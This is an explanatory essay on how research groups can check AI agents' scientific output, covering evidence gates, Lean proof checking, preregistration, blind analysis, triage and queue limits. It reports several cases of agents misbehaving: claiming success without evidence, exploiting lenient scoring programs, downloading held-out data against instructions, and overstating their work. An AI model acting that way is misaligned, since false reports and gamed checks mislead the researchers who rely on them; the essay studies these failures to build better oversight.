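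Chen tested the system on eight small computing tasks using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Without gates, the agents claimed success on all eight tasks without evidence for any of them. The paper gives a false-claim rate of 25% with only the second gate and 0% with both.

The 25% figure is misleading because the second gate blocked both of the claims in question, so neither would have reached a report. The first gate still helped by stopping badly specified tasks before they used any computing time. The whole procedure took 26 minutes instead of 24. But the experiment doesn't show that a group needs two gates to keep unsupported claims out. The paper's tables also give inconsistent counts, five and six, for the tasks that passed with one gate.

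Chen ran each task once and argues that this is enough because a run either exists in the log or doesn't. That is true of any single run, but an agent that fails to save a file on one attempt may save it on the next, so eight attempts are little evidence of how often agents fail to save files. Here again, the developer was testing their own tool.

Even a perfect version of EviBound would mostly catch missing evidence. For example, one sample contract accepts any validation loss (the error on data set aside during training) between 0 and 5, so a model that had seen the test answers would easily pass.

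### Rules for a particular science

Researchers can write rules against faults that are common in their field. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for brain imaging, where seventy teams once analysed the same dataset and no two used the same workflow. Its system, Brain Researcher, checks each proposed step against rules for the tool involved. For example, if a study compares two groups of patients, the rules can require that the groups are correctly matched to their scans and that no information from the test data enters training.

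Before a planned analysis starts, Brain Researcher writes a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success. It seals the card with a fingerprint so that later changes are detectable. After the analysis, it writes a "claim card" that marks the claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred, and lists the checks the claim passed and failed.

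One case shows why "qualified" is a useful category. Collaborators expected schizophrenia to affect connections between large divisions of the brain more than connections within them. Of 24 versions of the analysis, 12 supported this. Those 12 were all the versions that used either of two ordinary correlation measures, and the rest used one of two other measures of connection. An average or a report of any one version would have hidden that pattern.

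In the same case, an AI review missed a mistake that a person found by reading the code and the outputs. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent had taken over and counted every statistically significant difference as support for the hypothesis, including differences in the wrong direction, so support looked almost universal. The team added a rule that compares the direction of the result with the direction of the hypothesis, much as Bertran and colleagues had done after their auditor missed the same kind of error. A rule like this takes little effort to run and catches the mistake every time, but a team can write it only after someone has noticed the mistake.

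Brain Researcher's AI judges agreed closely with people on an easier question, whether a cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. People rechecked 272 of roughly 1,360 judgments and agreed with 96% of those 272. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. Every disagreement was between neighbouring grades, never between "supported" and "unsupported". By this standard, the system raised the share of properly supported claims from 4.6% to 22.0%, so most claims still failed.

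That agreement is no reason to trust the analyses, because judging a citation is a different task from spotting a reversed sign. The team tested the review of analyses separately on 60 prepared cases, and it accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. With only 16 invalid cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 19%. The developers assembled the cases themselves after adding the rule about direction, and they caution that the test doesn't measure how often flawed claims get through in real use.

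### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, a program can check the answer without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works only on such problems. One of its results is a 44-gate quantum circuit that finishes in six steps, while the best known circuit of that size took eight. A program checks the result by simulating the circuit and comparing the state it prepares with the intended one.

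With automatic tests, the hard part is making the checking program reliable. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of work. When an agent also writes the scoring program, the system first runs it on cases with known answers, and a second agent looks for invalid solutions that the program would accept. After the search, another agent that has never seen the scoring program writes a separate program to check the winning solution.

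In one of three fully automatic runs, the score still ranked worse solutions above better ones, and none of these safeguards detected the error. Most of them test whether a solution is valid and has the stated value, and a solution can pass both tests even when the ranking is wrong. A person might have caught the error in a minute by comparing two solutions and deciding which should rank higher.

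### Lean and very large proofs

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. In Lean, the language mentioned earlier with OpenAI's matrix result, a mathematician or an agent writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to confirm that every step follows from the rules. An agent can try many invalid steps on the way to a proof without misleading anyone, because the kernel rejects them.

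This has made it practical to have agents write enormous proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was the last remaining on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof checkers, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof. Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long. At a minute per 50-line page, a person reading eight hours a day would need about a year and a half to finish it, and very few people could follow it.

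The kernel can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company used it to write a tiny "proof" of the theorem, which Lean marked as correct. The next version fixed the bug, and the bug doesn't mean that Anthropic's proof relied on it. The usual protection is to run the proof through a second checker written by different people in a different programming language, since the two are unlikely to share a bug. This is quick for a proof, and it provides independence that is hard to get from a second AI reviewer.

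### Does the Lean theorem match the paper?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement, with all its definitions, means the same as the theorem in the paper. For example, if a file mistakenly defined "prime number" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime number is even.

OpenAI's matrix result shows how a small mismatch can arise. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as a power of *n*. The exponent is 3 for the schoolbook method, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's preprint of 24 November 2026 puts the lowest possible exponent at exactly 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8.

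The mismatch described earlier is that only the preprint's theorem allows division. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite number systems. But the preprint also gives an exact minimum of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or 131,072 for matrices with 256 rows. The Lean proof doesn't cover this minimum.

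Maier found the gap by reading a short file containing only the definitions and the theorem. A tool called Comparator can confirm that the long proof establishes exactly that theorem and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This divides the work well, since a person reads only the short file and software checks the rest. Maier didn't run Comparator, but outsiders soon rebuilt the proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two separate checkers accepted all of it, in a version of Lean with the bug fixed. Neither checker could have detected the missing division, because nothing in the Lean files is wrong.

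Other mismatches are larger. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a hurried reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean".

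The written proof can also differ from the formal one, even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An agent translating a written argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is then true, but a reader who trusts the written version, or borrows a step from it, may be relying on something that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, so no automatic translator can be perfect. People who know the subject resolve most of these ambiguities easily, which is a good reason to have one of them read the formal statement.

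### Why an experiment has no equivalent

Lean checks mathematical proofs automatically, and it would be convenient to have an equivalent for the rest of science. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a partial attempt, in which an agent proposes the assumptions behind an argument and a person approves or rejects them. Lean then checks that the conclusion follows.

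One of their tasks concerns a box of 50 balls. Somebody has drawn ten, all black, and similar boxes contain 75% black balls on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black, which depends on assumptions the question leaves out. With one common choice for how the boxes vary, the probability is about 82% if the drawn balls stay out of the box and about 84% if each goes back in before the next draw. Lean would certify either calculation, but choosing between them requires knowing whether the drawn balls were put back.

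Two agents each solved four such problems, which also included estimating the fish in a simulated lake and predicting how a cup of coffee cools. People had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines of Lean, or about an eighth. Their review was needed, since seven of the eight solutions took more than one round and one took six. These were toy problems that the system's developers chose and judged, and real studies may involve far more assumptions.

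Mathematical proofs rest on a few axioms that nearly everyone accepts, so once the statement is right, nothing is left to dispute. Laboratory results depend on assumptions such as that the thermometer was accurate, the cells were the right kind and the patients resembled those who will take the drug. Scientists also usually argue from observations to a theory, which no number of observations can logically prove. Lean can only confirm what follows from an assumed model of how the data arose.

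For the honesty study, Lean could certify that a drop from 180 to 110 false answers would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the model's answers to different questions were independent. An ordinary program could confirm that no test question appears word for word in the training data. Neither could show that the 1,000 questions resemble the ones users will ask, or that a model that has learned to say "I don't know" has become more honest.

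## How should a group decide what to check, and when to stop starting new work?

Good records and automatic tests make each check shorter, but judging a design still takes a person about two hours, and the invented group's agents produce 60 designs a week, so some results will go unchecked whatever the group does. The group can choose which ones, make sure nobody mistakes them for checked results, and start fewer analyses. Most rules for doing this come from older fields such as particle physics and factory inspection, and researchers have tested only a few of them on AI agents.

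### Labels that stay with a result

A group can label every result with the most demanding check that result has passed. Three labels (unchecked, re-executed and replicated) are enough for many groups. The invented group needs a fourth label for its half-day check.

| Label | What somebody has done | What colleagues may use the result for |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | At most read the report | Ideas, and analyses that will also count as unchecked |
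| Re-executed | Run the same code on the same data and got the same numbers | The same, with less risk of a missing file or misquoted number |
| Reviewed | Taken it through the first three levels of checking | Inputs to other analyses |
| Replicated | Confirmed it with new data or independently written code | Publications and expensive experiments |

The label has to pass to anything that uses the result. If an agent builds training examples from an unchecked list, the examples are unchecked too, even if somebody reads the agent's code carefully. Under this rule, Monday's list of 600 questions could still have reached Tuesday's agent, but the colleague planning an experiment on Wednesday would have seen "unchecked" next to the 30%.

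Using fixed terms for each kind of evidence also helps. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate. They use "checked on examples" when a tool tried particular cases, and "numerically supported" for evidence from approximate arithmetic. The convention is sensible but has little evidence behind it yet, because they demonstrate their framework on only two mathematical claims.

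*Beyond Memory* (2026) shows why such a convention is useful. Agents that shared a wiki with people recorded projections as if they were measurements, and later readers couldn't tell the two apart. One metric came out too high because it counted a model's hedged replies as positive evidence. An audit caught the mistake, but only because the wiki contained detailed records of each experiment.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents from four model families that shared a memory containing false claims. Agents that relied only on the memory almost always repeated a false claim if nothing contradicted it. Voting and AI judges let false claims through when the wording changed or the source looked authoritative. Only a rule based on the type of source kept out most false claims while still letting the agents answer questions.

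A status label can work in a similar way, as long as agents can't label their own results. Software can set "re-executed" after a successful rerun, and a person should set "reviewed". This takes very little work, since a program can pass labels along the links in the provenance records. The larger problem is that most results will be labeled "unchecked" at first, and people may stop noticing the label.

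### A person who answers for each claim

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which an agent's error causes harm and no person is clearly responsible. A group can narrow this gap by naming a person to answer for each claim that others use, such as a headline result or a list that other agents load. Four people can't meaningfully answer for every claim in 60 reports when each report contains dozens.

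A colleague who didn't work with the agent should check the analysis. In the farming trial, experts mostly adopted the agent's choices and then defended them with the agent's arguments, so the person who worked with the agent is a poor judge of the result. A colleague needs longer to understand the analysis, but the group gets a second opinion.

Eigner and colleagues limit the responsible person's involvement to four points. Before the run, she states the claims and what would count as success. Afterwards, she confirms that the tools interpreted the claims as she meant them, decides what to do about each mismatch an audit finds, and settles doubts about who contributed what. This is much less work than approving every step. However, neither the essay nor the framework comes with evidence that naming a person reduces errors.

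### A prediction and a plan before the run

Before starting an agent, a researcher can write down the result she expects and how the agent should analyse the data. At ten minutes per run, doing this for 60 runs a week would take ten hours, about as long as two and a half checks. She can then recognise a surprising result, and the checker can compare the code with the written plan.

A plan matters more when trying another version of an analysis takes almost no effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and several other choices. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to give the same result and present them as a robustness check.

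Most of the evidence that plans help comes from research on people. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Studies with plans registered in advance tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with plans reducing selective reporting, though researchers who register plans may also be more careful in other ways.

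An agent can get around preregistration by running the whole analysis in minutes and writing the "plan" afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a fix for studies in which a language model produces or labels the data. The researcher registers the plan, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance.

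One study tested whether false effects persist when the same analysis is run with a different model. It used 11 analysis set-ups and 20 models on two tasks with no real effect to find. One task was to look for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. When a set-up produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in about 73% of cases. In the study's own registered experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared with the next eligible model.

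The protocol is useful, but it failed to remove about a quarter of the false effects. The figure for the second task may also overstate how well the protocol works. That task was to say which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and a set-up counted as producing a false effect if it picked the second day at least 53% of the time instead of 50%. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so some of those effects may have been chance results that any second attempt would have removed.

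### Hiding the answer until the method is fixed

Physicists go further and hide the result from themselves. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement performed without looking at the answer. In an early example, the physicist Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio depended on an angle in his apparatus, and he measured that angle accurately only after completing the rest of the analysis.

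*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the habit that blinding is meant to prevent. An experimenter whose result disagrees with the accepted value looks for a bug, usually finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees. She then stops looking, which leaves in place any bugs that push the result towards that value.

According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections to its data and chosen which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

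*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes several ways to keep researchers from seeing the answer before they finish the analysis. They can develop the whole procedure on simulated data, or have software add a secret constant to the answer and remove it only when they have finished. They must also agree in advance to accept whatever result the procedure gives.

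In Moreno and colleagues' system for particle physics, the agent first works with simulated data, then tests the procedure on a random 10% of the real data. At the unblinding, a person can approve the full analysis, ask for changes or end the project.

One of their results shows why the agreement to accept the answer matters. The agent was measuring how often Higgs bosons decay into particles called taus, on a scale where standard theory predicts 1. Its first result on the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then found that it had used an arbitrary range for the size of one background. It replaced that range with a measurement it had already made and got 1.20 ± 1.13.

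The correction looks right, and both values are compatible with the theory. But the agent might not have looked for the problem if the first answer had been 1.20. Physicists have an unwritten rule against changing anything after unblinding unless leaving it alone would be plainly stupid. A group can follow that rule and still report both numbers, as Moreno and colleagues did.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent the study of unexpected events in the hidden data. It also argues that historical jumps in measured values came from better techniques and are not evidence of bias. These are good reasons to leave exploratory work unblinded, but weaker reasons against blinding a final test, especially since an agent can rewrite an analysis for simulated data in minutes.

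For the honesty study, the group could have the agent write its scoring script using made-up answers, then freeze the script before running it on real ones. Just hiding which model had the extra training wouldn't work well, because the retrained model's "I don't know" answers would identify it. The group should keep the real answers where the agent can't reach them, since DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out data despite instructions to avoid it.

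*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents with a related method. An agent develops one procedure on public data, and the testers then run it on sealed datasets where they have planted known signals. A group could likewise plant a known effect in artificial data and see whether the agent's script finds it.

### Which results to check first

Even with these rules, the group has 80 hours for work that needs 240. If it chose reports at random, each would have a one in three chance of being checked, by the formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026). *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) argues for a quick, imperfect screen of everything, then accurate checks of whatever it picks out.

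A group can reasonably choose what to check by asking how many other analyses depend on a result, how much harm a mistake would do, and how surprising the result is. On the first question, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) similarly argues that how much verification a machine-learning tool needs depends on how later inferences use its output. Surprise matters because a result that contradicts good earlier evidence is more likely to be wrong.

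The group can combine the answers by multiplying the chance of an error by the hours it would waste. The numbers here are invented.

| Result waiting for a check | Other analyses that depend on it | Chance it is wrong | Hours lost if it is | Expected loss in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of unknown practice questions, much longer than expected | 4 | 40% | 60 | 24 |
| Unsurprising headline result for a paper | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
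| "No effect" for a promising idea | 0 | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Another attempt that agrees with 19 others | 0 | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |

A check takes four hours, so the first three results are worth checking and the last isn't. Nothing else depends on the "no effect" result, but a mistake there could lead the group to abandon a good idea. The estimates are rough, but that matters little when the expected losses differ by a factor of 100.

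### A display for 103 papers

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a visual tool to help people decide which AI-written papers to read. Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 papers by FARS, a system that wrote over 166 papers in more than 417 continuous hours. An AI reviewing service had already scored the papers and described their weaknesses.

The tool turns this information into charts. One shows which weaknesses tend to occur together, and others show how topics and weaknesses change over time. Another plots each paper's review score against its novelty, measured by how rare its keywords are among the papers. Pal and Mueller suggest that experts start with papers that score high on both, and that researchers flag unusual but poorly reviewed ideas for further checks.

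About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores alone were little help in choosing between them. Pal and Mueller suggest spending more time on borderline papers. Low-scoring papers more often made weak comparisons with other methods, left out related work and did too little statistical testing.

This was a demonstration, and domain experts have not yet evaluated the tool. Nobody has shown that its users find more errors than people who pick papers at random. Its main weakness is that it relies on AI reviews, so a paper with leaked test data might get a high score and look like a promising discovery. None of the seven main charts shows how many later papers depend on a result, a number that would be especially useful for triage.

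### What random checks can show

Suppose 40 analyses are waiting, four of them are flawed, and the group checks ten at random. Even if each check is perfect, the chance of missing all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

| Random checks out of 40 | Average number of flawed analyses found, with perfect checks | Chance of finding none, with perfect checks | Chance of finding none, if a check catches 80% of flaws |
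|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 57% | 65% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.2% | 2% |

Random checks are therefore a poor way to remove errors from a set of results. They are better for estimating the error rate, though this also takes many checks. If 30 random checks from a large set find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 10%, because at that rate 30 checks would all come back clean about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean checks, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

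The same problem arises within a single long report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider reports that are equally likely to contain two false claims or none. If a reader checks five claims out of ten and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the report is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If the report has 80 claims, the same five checks raise that chance only to 53%, and the reader would have to check 40 claims and find nothing wrong to reach 80%. A group should therefore ask its agents for short reports.

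Targeted checks find more errors when the group knows where to look, but they can fail badly when it doesn't. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates this for nine agents that vote on yes-or-no questions. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared problem, such as a bad source, makes them all much less reliable. A checker can look at only some of the votes.

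| Which votes the checker examines | Wrong verdicts if agents err 80% of the time during a shared problem | Wrong verdicts if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Random votes | 9.1% | 9.4% |

Checking close votes works better until the shared problem becomes severe. The agents then agree on the wrong answer, so the vote isn't close and the checker skips it. In the severe case, checking the votes where a check would prevent the most errors cut wrong verdicts to 6.7%, but choosing those votes requires knowing how often shared problems occur. These results come from a mathematical model, and real agents may behave differently.

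Checking the most surprising results first has the same weakness, because it misses wrong results that look right. The example group could use most of its checks on the highest-ranked results and choose five a week at random from the rest. If the random checks keep finding errors, the ranking is placing some wrong results too low. Completing 30 random checks would take six weeks.

### A limit on waiting work

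Triage decides which results wait, but it doesn't shorten the queue. For that, the group can set a limit on unchecked analyses and start a new one only when there is room. Little's law, which *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) traces to a 1961 proof, gives the resulting delay:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait.

If 40 analyses are waiting, and each week 20 arrive and 20 are checked, the average wait is 40/20 = 2 weeks. Limiting the queue to 20 would cut the wait to one week. Without a limit, the wait keeps growing whenever analyses arrive faster than the group can check them. Changing the order of the queue doesn't change the average wait, so checking urgent results sooner makes the others wait longer.

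A group can instead limit its reviewers' hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week for an institution's examiners, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the reviewers from overload, but the backlog can still grow without limit, so the design also penalizes submissions beyond each person's allowance.

A long queue can also make the checks worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who has to decide which AI outputs deserve her time. It makes sense for her to check an output only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

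*θ* / (*κK*),

where *θ* is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, *κ* is how quickly her checking finds errors, and *K* is the cost of a missed error. As the queue grows, *θ* rises and she checks less. In one example, risky outputs became more common, the queue grew, and her threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. She therefore let more doubtful work through just when more of it was wrong. This is also a theoretical result, but it describes a sensible response to overload that a limit could prevent.

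One objection to limiting new analyses is that it wastes cheap computing. An agent sits idle when it could run an analysis for a few dollars, and that analysis might be the best of the year. The limit also delays correct discoveries.

This objection would be strong if the group were short of computing power. But when it can check only 20 analyses a week, starting 60 doesn't produce more checked results. It does give the group more to choose from, which helps if the screen is good. However, the screen relies partly on the agents' own reports, and agents that overstate their work tend to look better.

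The limit should apply only to work that needs a person's time. If a program can verify the answers, as with the quantum circuits described earlier, the group can let agents try as many as its budget allows. Twenty attempts at one question can count as one item toward the limit if one person will compare them. Agents can also use spare computing to run missing comparisons or repeat a result on fresh data, which makes the eventual check more useful.

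Some research venues have begun to use the same remedy. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* called a stopgap. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions for 2027, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*.

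Neither limit has kept the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The totals might have been higher without the limits, but a limit per person doesn't control how many people submit. A research group should therefore limit the size of its shared queue as well as each member's runs.

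### What laboratories report doing

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists by Ai2, an AI research institute. The scientists raised concerns about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several already check AI answers against the original publications. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. A written plan and a log would let researchers check the last two, but a list of what the agent read won't show which sources it left out.

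The 17 interviewees came from a network built through earlier surveys, and so small a group can't represent all of science. They described what they want, which doesn't show which safeguards work. One early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Doing so could ease the future shortage of experienced checkers mentioned earlier.

Two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team describe a more developed system in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). An AI reviewer examines every change to the product's code. A named "code owner" must also manually review and approve changes to the most critical parts. For less important parts, the team increasingly relies on the AI reviewer alone.

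The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing changes to particular files once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in them. When a change causes a failure, the team adds it to a set of tests that future versions of the reviewer must pass.

A research group could copy this gradual approach, but it would get less feedback. Faulty software tends to crash or annoy users, whereas a wrong finding may go unnoticed in a paper for years. The group would therefore need people to check findings at random to find out what its AI reviewer misses. The account also comes from a company that sells the product and gives no error rates.

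Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) reports that some of its teams limit how much work agents do each day to keep the amount people have to review manageable. Teams also give agents more independence on one type of task at a time, after repeated successes. The article doesn't give the limits or compare teams with and without them.

The Kempner Institute gives similar advice to researchers at Harvard. It recommends setting a budget and a stopping rule for agents that work in loops, and choosing points at which a person reviews intermediate output. It also tells researchers to treat the results of fully autonomous research as leads to verify, which amounts to labelling them "unchecked".

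### One week under these rules

The invented group has archived its old backlog with the label "unchecked" and set a limit of 40 waiting items. On Monday morning the queue is full, so the agents can't start anything new until somebody finishes a check. The four researchers have time for 20 half-day checks. They decide to check the 11 highest-ranked items and five chosen at random, and to use the time for the other four checks on a two-day replication.

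A colleague checks the list of practice questions first because four other analyses depend on it and its result was unexpected. The agent reported that the model failed to answer 30% of the questions, but the researcher responsible for the list had predicted about 20%. The colleague opens the script and finds the 20-word cut-off. He marks the list as failed, and the software suspends the four analyses. By the evening, an agent has rerun the test with full answers and corrected the list.

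On Tuesday, the honesty study is ready for unblinding. The agent wrote the scoring script using made-up answers, and the plan required the script to count refusals and include a comparison model trained on ordinary text. A colleague confirms that the code matches the plan and runs it on the real answers. The original model gives 180 false answers, the comparison model 175 and the retrained model 110, but the retrained model also refuses 400 questions. The researchers had agreed to accept the result, so they change the conclusion from "more honest" to "refuses more often" and label the new conclusion "reviewed".

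One researcher spends Wednesday and Thursday replicating an older finding for a paper, using new questions and a new script. The finding holds. Meanwhile, the random checks turn up a report that nobody had planned to look at again, which concluded "no effect" from a test with only 100 questions. With one error in five checks, the overall error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the group will keep counting errors.

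By Friday, 16 items have left the queue and 16 new ones have replaced them. One of the new items is a replication with 20 attempts at a single question, so the agents have run 35 new analyses instead of the usual 60. Without the replication, the group could have started four more items, but the paper would have rested on a result that nobody had tested twice.
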